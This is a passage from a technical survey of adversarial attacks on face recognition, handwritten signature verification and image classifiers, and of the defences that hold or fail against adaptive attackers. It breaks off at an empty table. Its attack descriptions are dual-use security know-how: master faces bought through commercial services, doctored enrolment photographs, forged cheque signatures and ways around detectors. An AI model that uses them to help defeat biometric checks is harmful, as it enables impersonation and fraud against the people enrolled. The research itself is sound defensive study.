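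*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the published master faces on six models from 2019 to 2021. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary impostor's face would. This is good evidence that the old faces don't work on newer models. The team did not search for new master faces on these models, so some may still exist.

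Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. It assumes a model that separates everybody perfectly, which rules out the crowding that master faces exploit. Under that assumption, the number of people who fit into the embedding space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number who fit around one master face grows only about as fast as the dimension cubed. In 128 or more dimensions, a master face could therefore match only a negligible share of people. The team also solved the problem only for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated the rest.

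Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*. Many companies build their face recognition on a commercial service, and often say which one. An attacker can buy access to the same service and study its model without interacting with the target system or knowing anything about the people enrolled there.

The service returns a similarity score for any two photographs. If the columns of A are the hidden embeddings of the attacker's own photographs, the full table of scores is

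S = AᵀA = (RA)ᵀ(RA)

for any rotation R. The scores therefore reveal the embeddings only up to an unknown rotation. That is enough, because rotating a cloud of points does not change which parts of it are crowded. The attack looks for a small set of points that together cover as many faces as possible, then reconstructs a portrait for each point.

The table gives the share of LFW faces that at least one of the attacker's pictures matched on the commercial service.

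| Tries | False acceptance rate per try | Ordinary photographs | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.49% | 1.37% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 2.92% | 5.22% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.294% | 0.817% |

The attack cost about $100 and clearly succeeded more often than an ordinary stranger would. Across all the settings tested on the service, its success rate was 1.75 to 6.57 times the stranger's. The paper's largest figure, 9.5 times, comes from an open-source model at a false acceptance rate of 0.001%, where five tries raised the share of people matched from 0.008% to 0.076%, which is still only about one person in 1,300.

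Access to the targeted service seems to matter. With five tries at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, master faces made on a different model matched 0.43% of LFW faces on the commercial service, slightly fewer than ordinary photographs did. On a second collection, they matched more faces than ordinary photographs did, so some of the crowding may be common to several models. Paik and colleagues suggest that the service could add random noise to its scores, which would make the attacker's map less accurate. They submitted only digital images and did not attack any live system.

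### A photograph that matches almost everyone

A master face is a new face. Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, instead started from a real person's photograph x and added a faint perturbation ν, with a maximum pixel change of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. They chose ν to bring the photograph's embedding as close as possible to those of many other people:

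minimise the average of ‖f(x + ν) − f(xⱼ)‖ over other people's photographs xⱼ

A universal perturbation usually works on many input images. Here, each starting photograph needs its own pattern, and the pattern is universal because it makes that photograph match many people, including people not used to compute it.

If an attacker got the altered photograph enrolled as, say, an employee's official picture, other people could pass as that employee. The table shows the share of unseen people's LFW photographs that matched, averaged over five starting photographs.

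| Model | Before the perturbation | After |
|---|---|---|
| VGG2 | 6.6% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 6.7% | 58% |
| VGG | 6.3% | 34% |
| InsightFace | 5.7% | 25% |

The thresholds were loose. Amada and colleagues set each one where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and unaltered photographs matched about 6% of strangers' pictures (first column). With stricter thresholds that gave a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the figures in the second column would be lower, perhaps much lower. InsightFace, the most advanced of the four models, was also the hardest to fool.

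These are white-box results, and the perturbations hardly transferred to other models. The highest transfer rate was 10%, from InsightFace to SphereFace, but SphereFace matched 7 to 11% of photographs without any perturbation, so even that rate may not be an effect of the perturbation.

### When the attacker knows the target

Impersonation is much easier when the attacker has a photograph of the target. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, impersonated targets this way with a single query of 100 faces to a commercial comparison service. The attack makes a new face for each target, so it is not universal.

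The service compares the target's photograph with 100 prepared reference faces, and the scores act as coordinates. A face rebuilt from 100 coordinates in a 512-dimensional space has an expected similarity to the target of roughly

√(100/512) ≈ 0.44

Kim and colleagues put the loosest typical threshold at about 0.34, so an incomplete set of coordinates can be enough to match. The reference faces all share an attribute, such as being male, and the rebuilt face has it too. The rebuilt face can therefore look like a man to people while the service matches it to a woman.

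In the main tests, up to 93.9% of the generated faces had the chosen attribute and matched their target at the service's default confidence threshold of 0.8. At 0.99, the level the provider recommends for police work, the best rate was 13.7% in the main tests and 41% on a collection of celebrity portraits. Paik and colleagues used different thresholds, but the gap between matching a known person and matching an unknown one is still very large.

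Kim and colleagues also tried the attack on dating apps. They made synthetic faces from their own selfies, uploaded them as profile pictures and passed the apps' live face checks using their real faces. The apps gave the fake profiles verification badges.

### Doors, border gates and remote checks

Office doors are the most exposed to master faces if the camera searches a whole list. Take 1,000 employees, a false acceptance rate of 0.01% and five tries. With the rates in the table above, and again assuming independence, ordinary photographs would match somebody with probability

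1 − (1 − 0.00049)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

and master faces with probability 0.76. Asking for a badge first would cut the attacker's chance to 0.143%. That helps far more than blocking master faces alone, which would still leave the stranger's 39%.

Master faces are of little use at a border gate, which normally compares the traveller only with the photograph in their passport. Terhörst and colleagues cite guidelines from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that recommend a false acceptance rate of 0.1% or lower. A traveller also can't easily hold a picture up to the camera with guards nearby.

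The passport photograph is the weaker point. Nguyen and colleagues describe face morphing, which blends two people's portraits so that both can use the same document, as a common attack on automated border control. Amada and colleagues' perturbation could in principle let many more people use one passport. But they tested it only in digital files, and printing or scanning the photograph might destroy the pattern.

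Remote identity checks seem the easiest to attack, because nobody watches the user. When a bank's app compares a selfie with an identity document, for example, the attacker controls both the room and the phone. A strict limit on failed attempts helps against master faces but not against a doctored reference photograph, which can work on the first try.

### What presentation-attack detection catches

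Liveness checks, formally called presentation-attack detection, should stop the simplest use of a master face, which is holding a picture of it up to the camera.

A picture of a master face can be enough to fool a system that has no liveness check. Nguyen and colleagues printed master faces on plain and photographic paper and displayed them on a laptop, and the images generally still produced false matches. None of the systems they tested had a liveness check. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest animating a master face with deepfake software to get past such a check, but they left this for later work. It is therefore unknown how often master faces would get past a good liveness check.

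Some attacks put no fake object in front of the camera for the detector to find. An attacker can bypass the camera and feed a digital image straight into the app, so the system needs a separate check that the video came from the camera. An attacker can also doctor the enrolled photograph, in which case the person at the camera is real and alive. The fake dating profiles passed this way. Checking the photograph when someone enrols, or taking it under supervision, would address that weakness.

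The detector would also accept the stranger at the office door, whose face is real and uncovered. The stranger has a 63% chance of matching one of the 1,000 people on the list.

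## Can adversarial noise defeat handwritten signature verification?

Adversarial noise can make signature software reject a genuine signature fairly easily. Getting a forgery accepted takes more noise and much better knowledge of the system. The attacks tested so far are image-specific, and there seems to be no published test of a universal perturbation on signatures.

### How software checks a signature

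Because offline verification works from a scan, the software has no record of how fast the pen moved or how hard it pressed. In the system that Hafemann and colleagues attacked, the software centres the signature on a blank canvas, shrinks it to 150 by 220 pixels and clears the background. A feature extractor φ then processes the image X, and the writer's own classifier scores the result. The team trained each classifier on five genuine signatures from its writer and five from each of the others. The simplest kind computes

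s = w·φ(X) + b

and accepts the signature if s is above a threshold. The weights w and b belong to the person whose name is on the document, so the software may accept a scan under one name and reject it under another.

A "random forgery" is another person's ordinary signature presented under the wrong name. A "skilled forgery" imitates the real signature and is much harder to detect. The threshold was set so that the system accepted forgeries at the same rate as it rejected genuine signatures. Without adversarial noise, it accepted 5 to 12% of skilled forgeries with learned features and 20 to 28% with handcrafted features.

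### Four ways to compute the noise

Hafemann and colleagues used four standard signature datasets with 350 writers in total. The learned features came from SigNet, a convolutional network trained on signatures. The handcrafted features, called CLBP, came from a fixed formula that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and counts the resulting patterns. They tested each type of feature with a linear classifier and with a non-linear one that compares a signature's features with stored examples.

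They computed the noise in four ways:

- The fast gradient method takes a single gradient step.
- The Carlini–Wagner method takes many steps and looks for the smallest noise that works.
- Simulated annealing tries small random changes and mostly keeps those that move the score the right way.
- The decision-based method starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer and moves it towards the original, using only the system's decisions.

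The Carlini–Wagner method solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c·g(X + δ)

where δ is the noise and g is large while the classifier still gives the right answer. A search finds the smallest c that changes the answer. Only the last two methods work on CLBP, because its comparisons change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

For each writer under attack, the team chose one genuine signature, one random forgery and one skilled forgery that the software had judged correctly. They then varied what the attacker knew. The table gives results for the SigNet features, and its ranges cover the two classifiers. The forgery columns show results for the Carlini–Wagner method.

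| What the attacker has | Genuine rejected, one step | Genuine rejected, Carlini–Wagner | Random forgery accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 98–99% | 100% | 95–97% | 99–100% |
| The feature extractor, but not the signatures used to train the classifiers | 97–98% | 80–92% | 47–75% | 72–83% |
| A network of the same design, trained on other writers | 60–64% | 7–9% | 0% | 2% |

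When the attacker had full knowledge of the verification system, each of the four methods made it reject at least 98% of genuine signatures. Only Carlini–Wagner reliably made it accept forgeries. The one-step method worked on about 1% of random forgeries and 20 to 29% of skilled ones, and the two gradient-free methods never worked on a random forgery.

Those last failures are weak evidence of security. Annealing and the decision-based method ran for at most 1,000 rounds, far fewer than the searches that found universal perturbations for medical classifiers used. The decision-based method also can't fail once it has an accepted image to start from, so it must have failed because it never had one. An attacker with a genuine signature from the victim would.

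### How much noise a forgery needs

Getting a genuine signature rejected took Carlini–Wagner noise of about 1.4, measured as the root mean square change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. Getting a forgery accepted took 3.2 to 3.6 for skilled forgeries and 6.1 to 6.6 for random ones, the latter over four times the noise needed for genuine signatures. Face recognition shows the same asymmetry, with evasion easier than impersonation.

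Getting a genuine signature rejected probably takes about as much noise as fooling a photograph classifier, and getting a random forgery accepted probably takes about six times as much. Hafemann and colleagues write that attacks on photographs need nearly a thousand times less noise, citing a figure of 0.004, but they probably compared numbers on different scales. They describe the photograph attack as working on pixel values from 0 to 1, and 0.004 on that scale is about 1 on the scale they use for signatures. The noise on their example of a random forgery is still easy to see, partly because it lies on blank paper.

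With handcrafted CLBP features and the non-linear classifier, the decision-based method got every genuine signature rejected using average noise of about a billionth of a pixel step. On a blank background, every pixel equals its neighbours, so even a tiny difference can change the pattern that CLBP counts. Such noise would vanish when the attacker saved the image with whole-number pixel values, as ordinary image files require. The same classifier never accepted a forgery, while the linear classifier accepted 37 to 46% of them.

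Rounding is less of an obstacle for the SigNet attacks. It can make the noise ineffective, but an attacker can use more computation to adjust pixels one at a time until the rounded image fools SigNet.

### Every new writer is a new class

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to a forger who doesn't have the bank's software. The attacker in that test knew the network's design and training procedure and had several genuine signatures from the victim, and lacked only the trained network and the signatures used to train the system. Even so, no random forgeries passed and, judging by the percentages, only three or four of about 174 skilled ones did.

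Adversarial noise transfers more easily between photograph classifiers trained on the same classes than between signature networks trained on different people. The signature networks share no classes, so they may rely on different details of handwriting.

Practice helps a forger more than this kind of noise does. If a system accepts 7% of skilled forgeries without noise, and adding noise gets 2% of the rest accepted, the total rises to only about 9%.

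Carlini–Wagner noise transfers badly partly because the method stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary of the attacker's own model. The one-step method adds about three times as much noise to genuine signatures, and the SigNet system still rejected 60 to 64% of them. With annealing, it rejected about half, whether or not the attacker had the right network. This suggests that the system rejects many genuine signatures simply because they are noisy. Comparing these attacks with plain random noise would help show how much the optimisation adds.

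Better surrogates may improve transfer. *DR-SigAttack* describes image-specific noise computed on a surrogate network tuned to pick out distinctive strokes, and reports strong transfer on three signature collections, even after several defences. The 2% figure comes from one surrogate and one set of attacks, so a stronger attack could do better.

### Cleaning the background

Unlike a photograph, a signature image should be blank except for the ink, so noise in the background can be erased. Hafemann and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks a brightness threshold to separate ink from paper, and cleared everything fainter than the threshold. On SigNet, this stopped nearly all the annealing and decision-based attacks. The one-step attack on genuine signatures still worked 86 to 89% of the time, because more of its noise was strong enough to remain.

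They also tried adversarial training, and the most effective version raised the noise needed for a random forgery from about 6 to 11. But an attacker with full knowledge of the system could still use Carlini–Wagner successfully on nearly every signature. Combining the two defences gave a less obvious result, and the table shows the Carlini–Wagner success rate before and after background removal.

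| Attack | Ordinary SigNet | Adversarially trained SigNet |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected | 100% → 18–22% | 100% → 76–77% |
| Random forgery accepted | 96–99% → 0% | 98% → 45–63% |
| Skilled forgery accepted | 100% → 12–14% | 100% → 77–84% |

Background removal worked much worse on the trained network, probably because attacking that network takes stronger noise, which is more likely to pass the threshold as ink. The two defences partly cancel out, at least against an attacker who ignores the threshold.

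An attacker who knows about the cleaning can make every mark dark enough to survive it. Hafemann and colleagues point out that this makes gradient methods harder to use, because each pixel must then be either blank or fairly dark. They didn't test such an attack, but others soon found a way around the problem.

### Noise on the strokes

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations*, put noise only on the pen strokes. Their method needs no gradients and repeatedly adjusts which stroke pixels it alters and by how much. It succeeded 92.1% of the time against a leading verification method, with noise they describe as almost invisible, and it still worked after background cleaning. The success rate doesn't separate rejected genuine signatures from accepted forgeries, which matters a great deal because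 getting forgeries accepted was much harder in 2019.

Other systems have no classifier for each writer. Like face recognition, they compare embeddings, accepting a pair of signatures if the distance is below a threshold τ, so a bank can add a customer without training anything. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, attacked a system of this kind, also called SigNet. Starting from a forgery x and a genuine signature g, they looked for an altered forgery x′ by minimising

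α‖f(x′) − f(g)‖₂ / τ + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + γL_style + ηL_tv

The first term pulls the embeddings together and becomes zero once the pair would match. The second keeps the image close to the original forgery. L_style compares correlations between the network's internal features so that the forgery takes on the texture of the real handwriting. L_tv discourages speckle.

The attack got 99.7% of forgeries accepted on CEDAR, an English-language collection, and 82.9% on a Bengali collection. Without the style term, the rates were 92.3% and 65.0%. After adversarial training, they were 93.7% and 51.8%. The attack is white-box and image-specific, and the attacker needs a clear copy of the victim's signature.

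Standard attacks got no forgeries accepted in the same experiments, even when Guo and colleagues restricted the noise to the strokes. They suggest that such noise disrupts how the model processes the signature's overall scale. But their own method without the style term is still mainly a gradient search for a smaller distance, and it succeeded on most forgeries. The standard attacks' failure may therefore reflect how they were adapted, and the different noise limits, more than any natural resistance to noise.

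### Could one pattern work on many signatures?

*Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a universal attack, with a network that generates noise for any signature in a single pass. Training this generator requires full access to the verification model, but the attacker can then reuse it on new signatures without further access. The attack is not fully universal because each signature gets different noise.

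The attack lowered the accuracy of three signature systems, by changing pixel values by at most 16:

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| SigNet | 100% | 50.0% |
| SigScatNet | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet trained on CEDAR | 97.0% | 50.1% |

If half the test pairs match, a system that rejects every pair scores 50%. Rejected genuine signatures could therefore fully explain the first and last results, but not SigScatNet's 32.4%. Even if SigScatNet rejected every genuine pair, it must also have accepted at least 35% of the pairs that didn't match.

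However, Zhao and colleagues altered both signatures in each pair. A forger normally controls only the new one, since the bank holds the reference. They didn't test that case, so we can't tell from their results how many forgeries would be accepted if the reference were unaltered.

A truly universal pattern is harder to use on signatures than on photographs because pen strokes are in different places in each signature. If strokes cover 5% of the canvas and their positions in two signatures are unrelated, only about 5% of the noise confined to one signature's strokes would land on the other's. The rest would fall on blank paper, where it is visible and the software may delete it. Centring the signatures would increase the overlap somewhat, but not enough to make a faint universal pattern easy to hide.

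A fixed pattern that gets genuine signatures rejected seems feasible, since SigNet easily rejects noisy ones. Getting a false signature accepted is harder because each writer has a separate classifier or reference. One pattern might make many people's signatures pass as one victim's, but making any signature pass under any name would be much harder.

### Forging without noise

A forger can also make a better imitation instead of adding noise to a bad one. In *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification*, Bird (2022) had two inexpensive drawing robots copy 25 genuine signatures in pen. The verification model accepted six of one robot's copies and eight of the other's. It also accepted about 30% of 1,000 images from a generative network, although many of these looked more like clouds of pixels than signatures.

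The model wasn't very reliable to begin with, since it misjudged about 13% of human signatures and forgeries. After Bird trained it on further robot and generated examples, it accepted two or three of the 25 robot copies and 5% of the generated images. The extra training helped against the same robots, but the test didn't include a new machine.

Later generators seem stronger. Amjad, Goeller and colleagues (2024), in *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)*, report success rates of 80 to 100% for generated forgeries. Giazitzis, Diaz and colleagues (2024) made artificial variants of signatures and found that these variants degraded one verification system more than twice as much as skilled human forgeries did. These attacks aren't universal either, because they make a new image for each forgery. However, the forger doesn't have to hide any noise.

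### Depositing a cheque by phone

Most of the noise experiments used digital files. The clearest case of a customer supplying such a file is a banking app that accepts a photograph of a cheque. Someone who can get an edited image into the app can add noise after taking the photograph. On paper, the attacker can add ink but can't make the page lighter. In early tests by Hafemann and colleagues, this restriction alone raised the necessary noise by about 50%. Printed noise would also have to work despite small shifts and rotations when the customer photographs the cheque.

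Real cheques differ from the images in these studies. In *Enhanced Bank Check Security*, Khan, Shehzadi and colleagues (2024) note that the usual signature datasets contain cropped signatures on white backgrounds, while cheques have logos, printed lines and patterns that can overlap the signature. A busy background could make adversarial noise harder for people to see and for software to remove. But the verification software must first find and crop the signature, and noise computed for a neatly centred image may no longer work after that step.

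Several of the strongest attacks assume that the forger already has a good copy of the victim's signature. A forger who has that copy and can edit the cheque image could paste the signature onto it. Adversarial noise is better than pasting only if the bank checks for exact copies of earlier signatures, or if the forger wants to avoid leaving such a copy.

Hafemann and colleagues also describe an insider attack, which they didn't test. An insider might get the software to accept another person's signature by adding noise to a customer's stored reference signatures, which would still look right to a clerk. This resembles enrolling a doctored photograph in a face recognition system. The bank could detect the change if it kept a protected original of each reference.

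For a bank, a false rejection usually costs less than an accepted forgery if a clerk reviews the cheque before the bank refuses it. Software that rejects cheques automatically would be easier to disrupt, and it could help someone deliberately write a cheque that the recipient can't cash.

### Denying one's own signature

A signer could use the same attack to later deny having signed a contract. People already disguise their signatures to do this, but a strange signature may make the other party suspicious. Adversarial noise leaves the shape of the handwriting intact, so the other party sees a normal signature while the software labels it a forgery. The signer can then cite that result as evidence.

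This attack would work best when the parties exchange scans, because the signer creates the file and it takes little noise to make a verifier reject a genuine signature. It would work badly if the other party has the signed paper. A new scan wouldn't contain noise the signer added only to the file, and a document examiner could compare the strokes with other signatures.

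## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Few defences against universal attacks work well once the attacker designs the pattern with the defence in mind. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but not safe, and most tools that detect or erase adversarial patterns fail when attacked directly. Certified defences guarantee the right answer on some images, but only against patches up to a set size. Measures outside the model, such as signed image files or a second sensor, are therefore often a better choice.

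### What counts as a fair test

Suppose a hospital installs a filter g that removes faint noise from each scan before the classifier f processes it, and a detector D that gives each scan an alarm score. An old perturbation may stop working. But an attacker who knows about both can compute a new one:

maximise (1/n) Σ [L(f(g(xᵢ + v)), yᵢ) − λ D(xᵢ + v)] subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

An attacker who knows the defence can use an adaptive attack, which is the usual universal attack with the defence's filter included and a penalty, weighted by λ, for raising the alarm. For example, removing the background from signature scans stopped some attacks, but later attacks succeeded by putting the noise on the pen strokes.

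A defence can withstand an adaptive attack and still be insecure. Some defences include random steps or steps with no useful gradient, so a gradient search can fail even though a working pattern exists. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) warn in *Learning to Verify* that such failures can make a defence look robust when the attack was weak. They recommend attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

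A fair test also has to measure how much a defence worsens performance on ordinary images, since a system could block every attack by rejecting every image. If a detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean scans, a hospital with 1,000 clean scans a day has to check 50 of them by hand.

### Training on universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the first universal attack and also tried the first defence against it. They retrained VGG-F on images perturbed with ten precomputed patterns, scaling each pattern to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image because a fixed size led to more overfitting. A new perturbation still fooled the retrained network 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%, and the network made slightly more errors on clean images. Retraining medical classifiers in much the same way clearly helped only with retinal scans.

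In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a fixed set of patterns learns to resist only those patterns. A better method updates the pattern as the network learns:

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + v), yᵢ)

θ stands for the network's weights. The inner problem finds the most harmful universal perturbation for the current network, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to withstand it. Solving the inner problem afresh for every batch of images is slow, because taking N steps each time makes training take N + 1 times as long as usual.

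Mummadi and colleagues proposed "shared adversarial training" in 2019, which computes new universal perturbations during training but still needs about 20 times the usual computation. Shafahi and colleagues' "universal adversarial training" (2020) needs much less, because it keeps one perturbation throughout instead of restarting the attack from zero. Each batch updates the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. In 2021, Benz and colleagues gave each class its own perturbation, because a single one harms some classes more than others. According to the survey, this greatly improved robustness and spread it more evenly across classes.

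Zhang and colleagues described adversarial training as the only defence they knew of that strong white-box attacks had not broken. Such attacks can still succeed against it, but the measured improvement is real. That improvement may be limited to the kinds of attack used in training. Kilany and Mahfouz note that face verification systems trained to withstand certain attacks remain vulnerable to others, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on faint noise to resist a printed patch.

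### Cleaning and detecting faint noise

Another defence is to leave the classifier unchanged and clean its input. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a "perturbation rectifying network" in front of the classifier. They trained the network so that the classifier would give each perturbed image the same label as the clean original. Computing hundreds of universal perturbations for training would have taken too long, so they made extra ones by taking small random steps along the directions of those they already had. This relies on the finding that effective perturbations share certain directions.

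A separate detector examines what the rectifier removed from the image. If this looks like an adversarial perturbation, the classifier receives the cleaned image. Otherwise, it receives the original. Most clean images should therefore reach the classifier unaltered, which limits the loss of accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a similar approach for faces, in which the software purifies only suspicious images so that it doesn't reject too many genuine users.

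The rectifier worked on up to 97.5% of unseen images with unseen perturbations, and a rectifier trained for one network also protected another. But this figure is for an attacker who doesn't have the rectifier. In a footnote, Akhtar and colleagues concede that an attacker who had it could compute a stronger attack through the rectifier and the network it protects, so they suggest keeping the rectifier secret. They expect the detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily, but an adaptive attacker would also try to keep the detector's alarm score low.

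Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the detector. Their own detector is a second network, called the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They trained it to give the correct label to adversarial images designed to fool both networks. When the classifier gives an image x the label ŷ, the system rejects the image if

1 − p(ŷ | x) ≥ τ

where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to that label. They set the threshold τ for each class so that the system would reject about 5% of clean images.

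They attacked the verifier and four older detectors, tailoring each attack to the detector it had to evade. The table shows the share of successful adversarial images that the detectors failed to reject. The first two columns cover attacks that change each pixel by at most 8, and the last covers a Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits the overall size of the change instead. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

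| Images | Four older detectors | Verifier | Verifier, Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 97–99% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | nearly 100% | 51% | 38% |

The older detectors were almost useless. The verifier caught nearly half of the attacks of the kind it was trained on, but on two of the three datasets it caught almost no Carlini–Wagner attacks. Most of its advantage came from adaptive training. Without it, the share of attacks that got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

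The paper also used "signatures", patterns of internal activity typical of each class, to make the training attacks more convincing. This improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but weakened its defence. On CIFAR-10, 57% of attacks got past the verifier trained with signatures, compared with 51% without them.

These attacks were all image-specific. A universal perturbation would have to get past both networks on many images at once, so it would probably succeed less often, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test one.

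### Finding and removing patches

A patch should be easier to remove than faint noise because it is visible and occupies only part of the image. Most patch defences try to locate the patch, cover it and run the object detector on the result. Covering it with plain black generally works well enough.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, with full access to the detectors, to make 94 types of universal patch. They added the patches to test photographs from two collections, producing 94,000 images. They then tested 11 defences, measuring average precision (AP), the single-class version of mAP, for people.

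The table shows results for eight defences against patches that hide people. The average covers all 11 object detectors, which averaged 30.7 without a defence. The "lowest" column gives the worst result for any detector and attack.

| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
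| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | Easy to bypass |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easy to bypass |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | Fairly robust |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | Fairly robust |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | Fairly robust |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard did about equally well on average, but NutNet's worst-case result was the best. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't resemble ordinary images. It takes 71 milliseconds per image, so it can process about 14 images a second, which is too slow for every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow to use in a moving car.

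How accurately a defence locates the patch turned out to be a poor guide to how well it stops the attack, though many earlier studies judged defences this way. NAPGuard, a network trained to find patches, located them best, but NutNet left attackers with the lowest success rate. A defence works only if the object detector can still find the person afterwards, and one that covers the whole patch can also cover too much of the person.

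Except for PAD, the defences that best resisted adaptive attacks were the weakest against ordinary patches. Jedi looks for areas with unusually dense, unpredictable detail, and Zmask for unusually strong activity inside the network. Patches seem to need these properties, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can avoid by making the patch smoother.

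PAD seems to combine good protection with resistance to adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues say it resists them because it uses a large segmentation model, SAM, which makes it hard to optimise a patch with gradients. They say DIFFender is robust because its model involves randomness. Neither explanation rules out that a different search could find a patch that works. A search without gradients might succeed against PAD, although 10,000 tries at 30 seconds each would take about three and a half days on one machine.

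PAD also did worse when Zheng and colleagues used a real camera to test 30 types of printed patch at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. Several other defences overtook PAD, which often mistook people for patches and removed them. All the defences were weakest when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

A defence can do more harm than the attack. The patches were fairly weak against YOLOv7, which still scored 65.1 without any defence. NutNet lowered the score to 63.7 and DIFFender to 56.5, presumably by removing parts of the image that YOLOv7 needed.

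Zheng and colleagues also found that defences helped less against "naturalistic" patches, which resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog. SAC, for example, found almost none of the area these patches covered. But these patches were also much less effective. Without a defence, they left AP at 71 to 73, compared with 34 to 44 for three more conspicuous kinds, so the defences had less lost AP to recover. With PAD, AP was higher for the naturalistic patches (83 to 85) than for the others (68 to 74).

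Retraining three of the defences on the new patch collection raised AP by 15 points on average. The effect on patches left out of the training data varied widely. On one such patch, retraining raised the score of one defence, SAC, from 4.2 to 71.3, but that of another, Adyolo, only from 18.3 to 22.4. Better training data helps against patches that already exist, but an attacker can still compute a new one against the retrained defence.

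### Guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer on certain images. The proof covers every pattern, including universal and adaptive ones, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker on those images.

*PatchCleanser* provides such a guarantee for any image classifier. It moves a mask across the image in steps, chosen so that at least one position completely covers the patch. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence that builds on this method, gives the minimum width of the mask:

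m = p + s − 1

Here p is the width of the largest patch and s is the step from one mask position to the next.

If an image is a single row of ten pixels, the patch is two pixels wide and the mask moves three pixels at a time, the mask must be 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 pixels wide. Its three positions cover pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10, and every pair of neighbouring pixels lies within at least one of these ranges.

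Now suppose the image shows a stop sign, but a patch on pixels 5 and 6 makes the classifier answer "speed limit". PatchCleanser works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the image once with each mask. With pixels 1–4 or 7–10 masked, the patch is still visible and the answer is "speed limit". With pixels 4–7 masked, the answer is "stop sign". If all three answers had agreed, PatchCleanser would have stopped here.
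2. It checks the minority answer by keeping pixels 4–7 masked and adding each of the other masks in turn. The patch remains hidden, so the answer is still "stop sign". PatchCleanser accepts this answer, even though it lost the first round by two to one.

The second round also detects a false minority answer. If the patch were visible when the classifier gave that answer, one of the added masks would cover the patch and the answer would change, so PatchCleanser would keep the majority answer.

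This reasoning works if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The share of test images that pass this check is the "certified robust accuracy". *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that this share is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under patch attacks.

The guarantee requires either large masks, which hide much of the image, or many classifications. In the example, the first and third masks together hide eight of the ten pixels, which leaves little of the sign to recognise. With a step of one, the mask would be only two pixels wide, and two masks would hide at most four pixels. But there would be nine masks and 36 pairs, so certifying the image would take 45 classifications instead of six. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels,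 notes the same trade-off, and larger patches always need larger masks. Developers can help the classifier recognise masked images by training it on images with blocks cut out.

The guarantee doesn't cover faint noise spread over the whole image, because no mask hides all of it. It also fails if the patch is larger than the developer assumed, so it may not cover a sticker that takes up a fifth of a traffic sign.

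ObjectSeeker gives object detectors a guarantee, but only against attacks that hide objects. It draws lines across the image, runs the detector with one side of each line masked, and combines the boxes. If one of the masks covers the patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object. That is harder when the patch is on a pedestrian's chest, because masking the patch hides much of the person too. The guarantee does not cover attacks that make the detector see a stop sign that isn't there, which are more promising against cars that remember signs.

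Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against the universal patch attack T-SEA. With one patch in the image, YOLOv3 scored 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, 86.6 with PAD and 87.4 with NutNet. They conclude that defences without guarantees, such as PAD and NutNet, perform better, but this test didn't use patches designed to defeat those defences. With a second patch, ObjectSeeker's score fell only to 68.9, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

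### What suits each domain

PAD takes 30 seconds, which is too slow for a car, and masking can't remove faint noise from a hospital's images. The best defence therefore depends on who controls the camera, how quickly the system must respond and whether a person can check the answer.

| Domain | Useful measure | What it makes harder | What an informed attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
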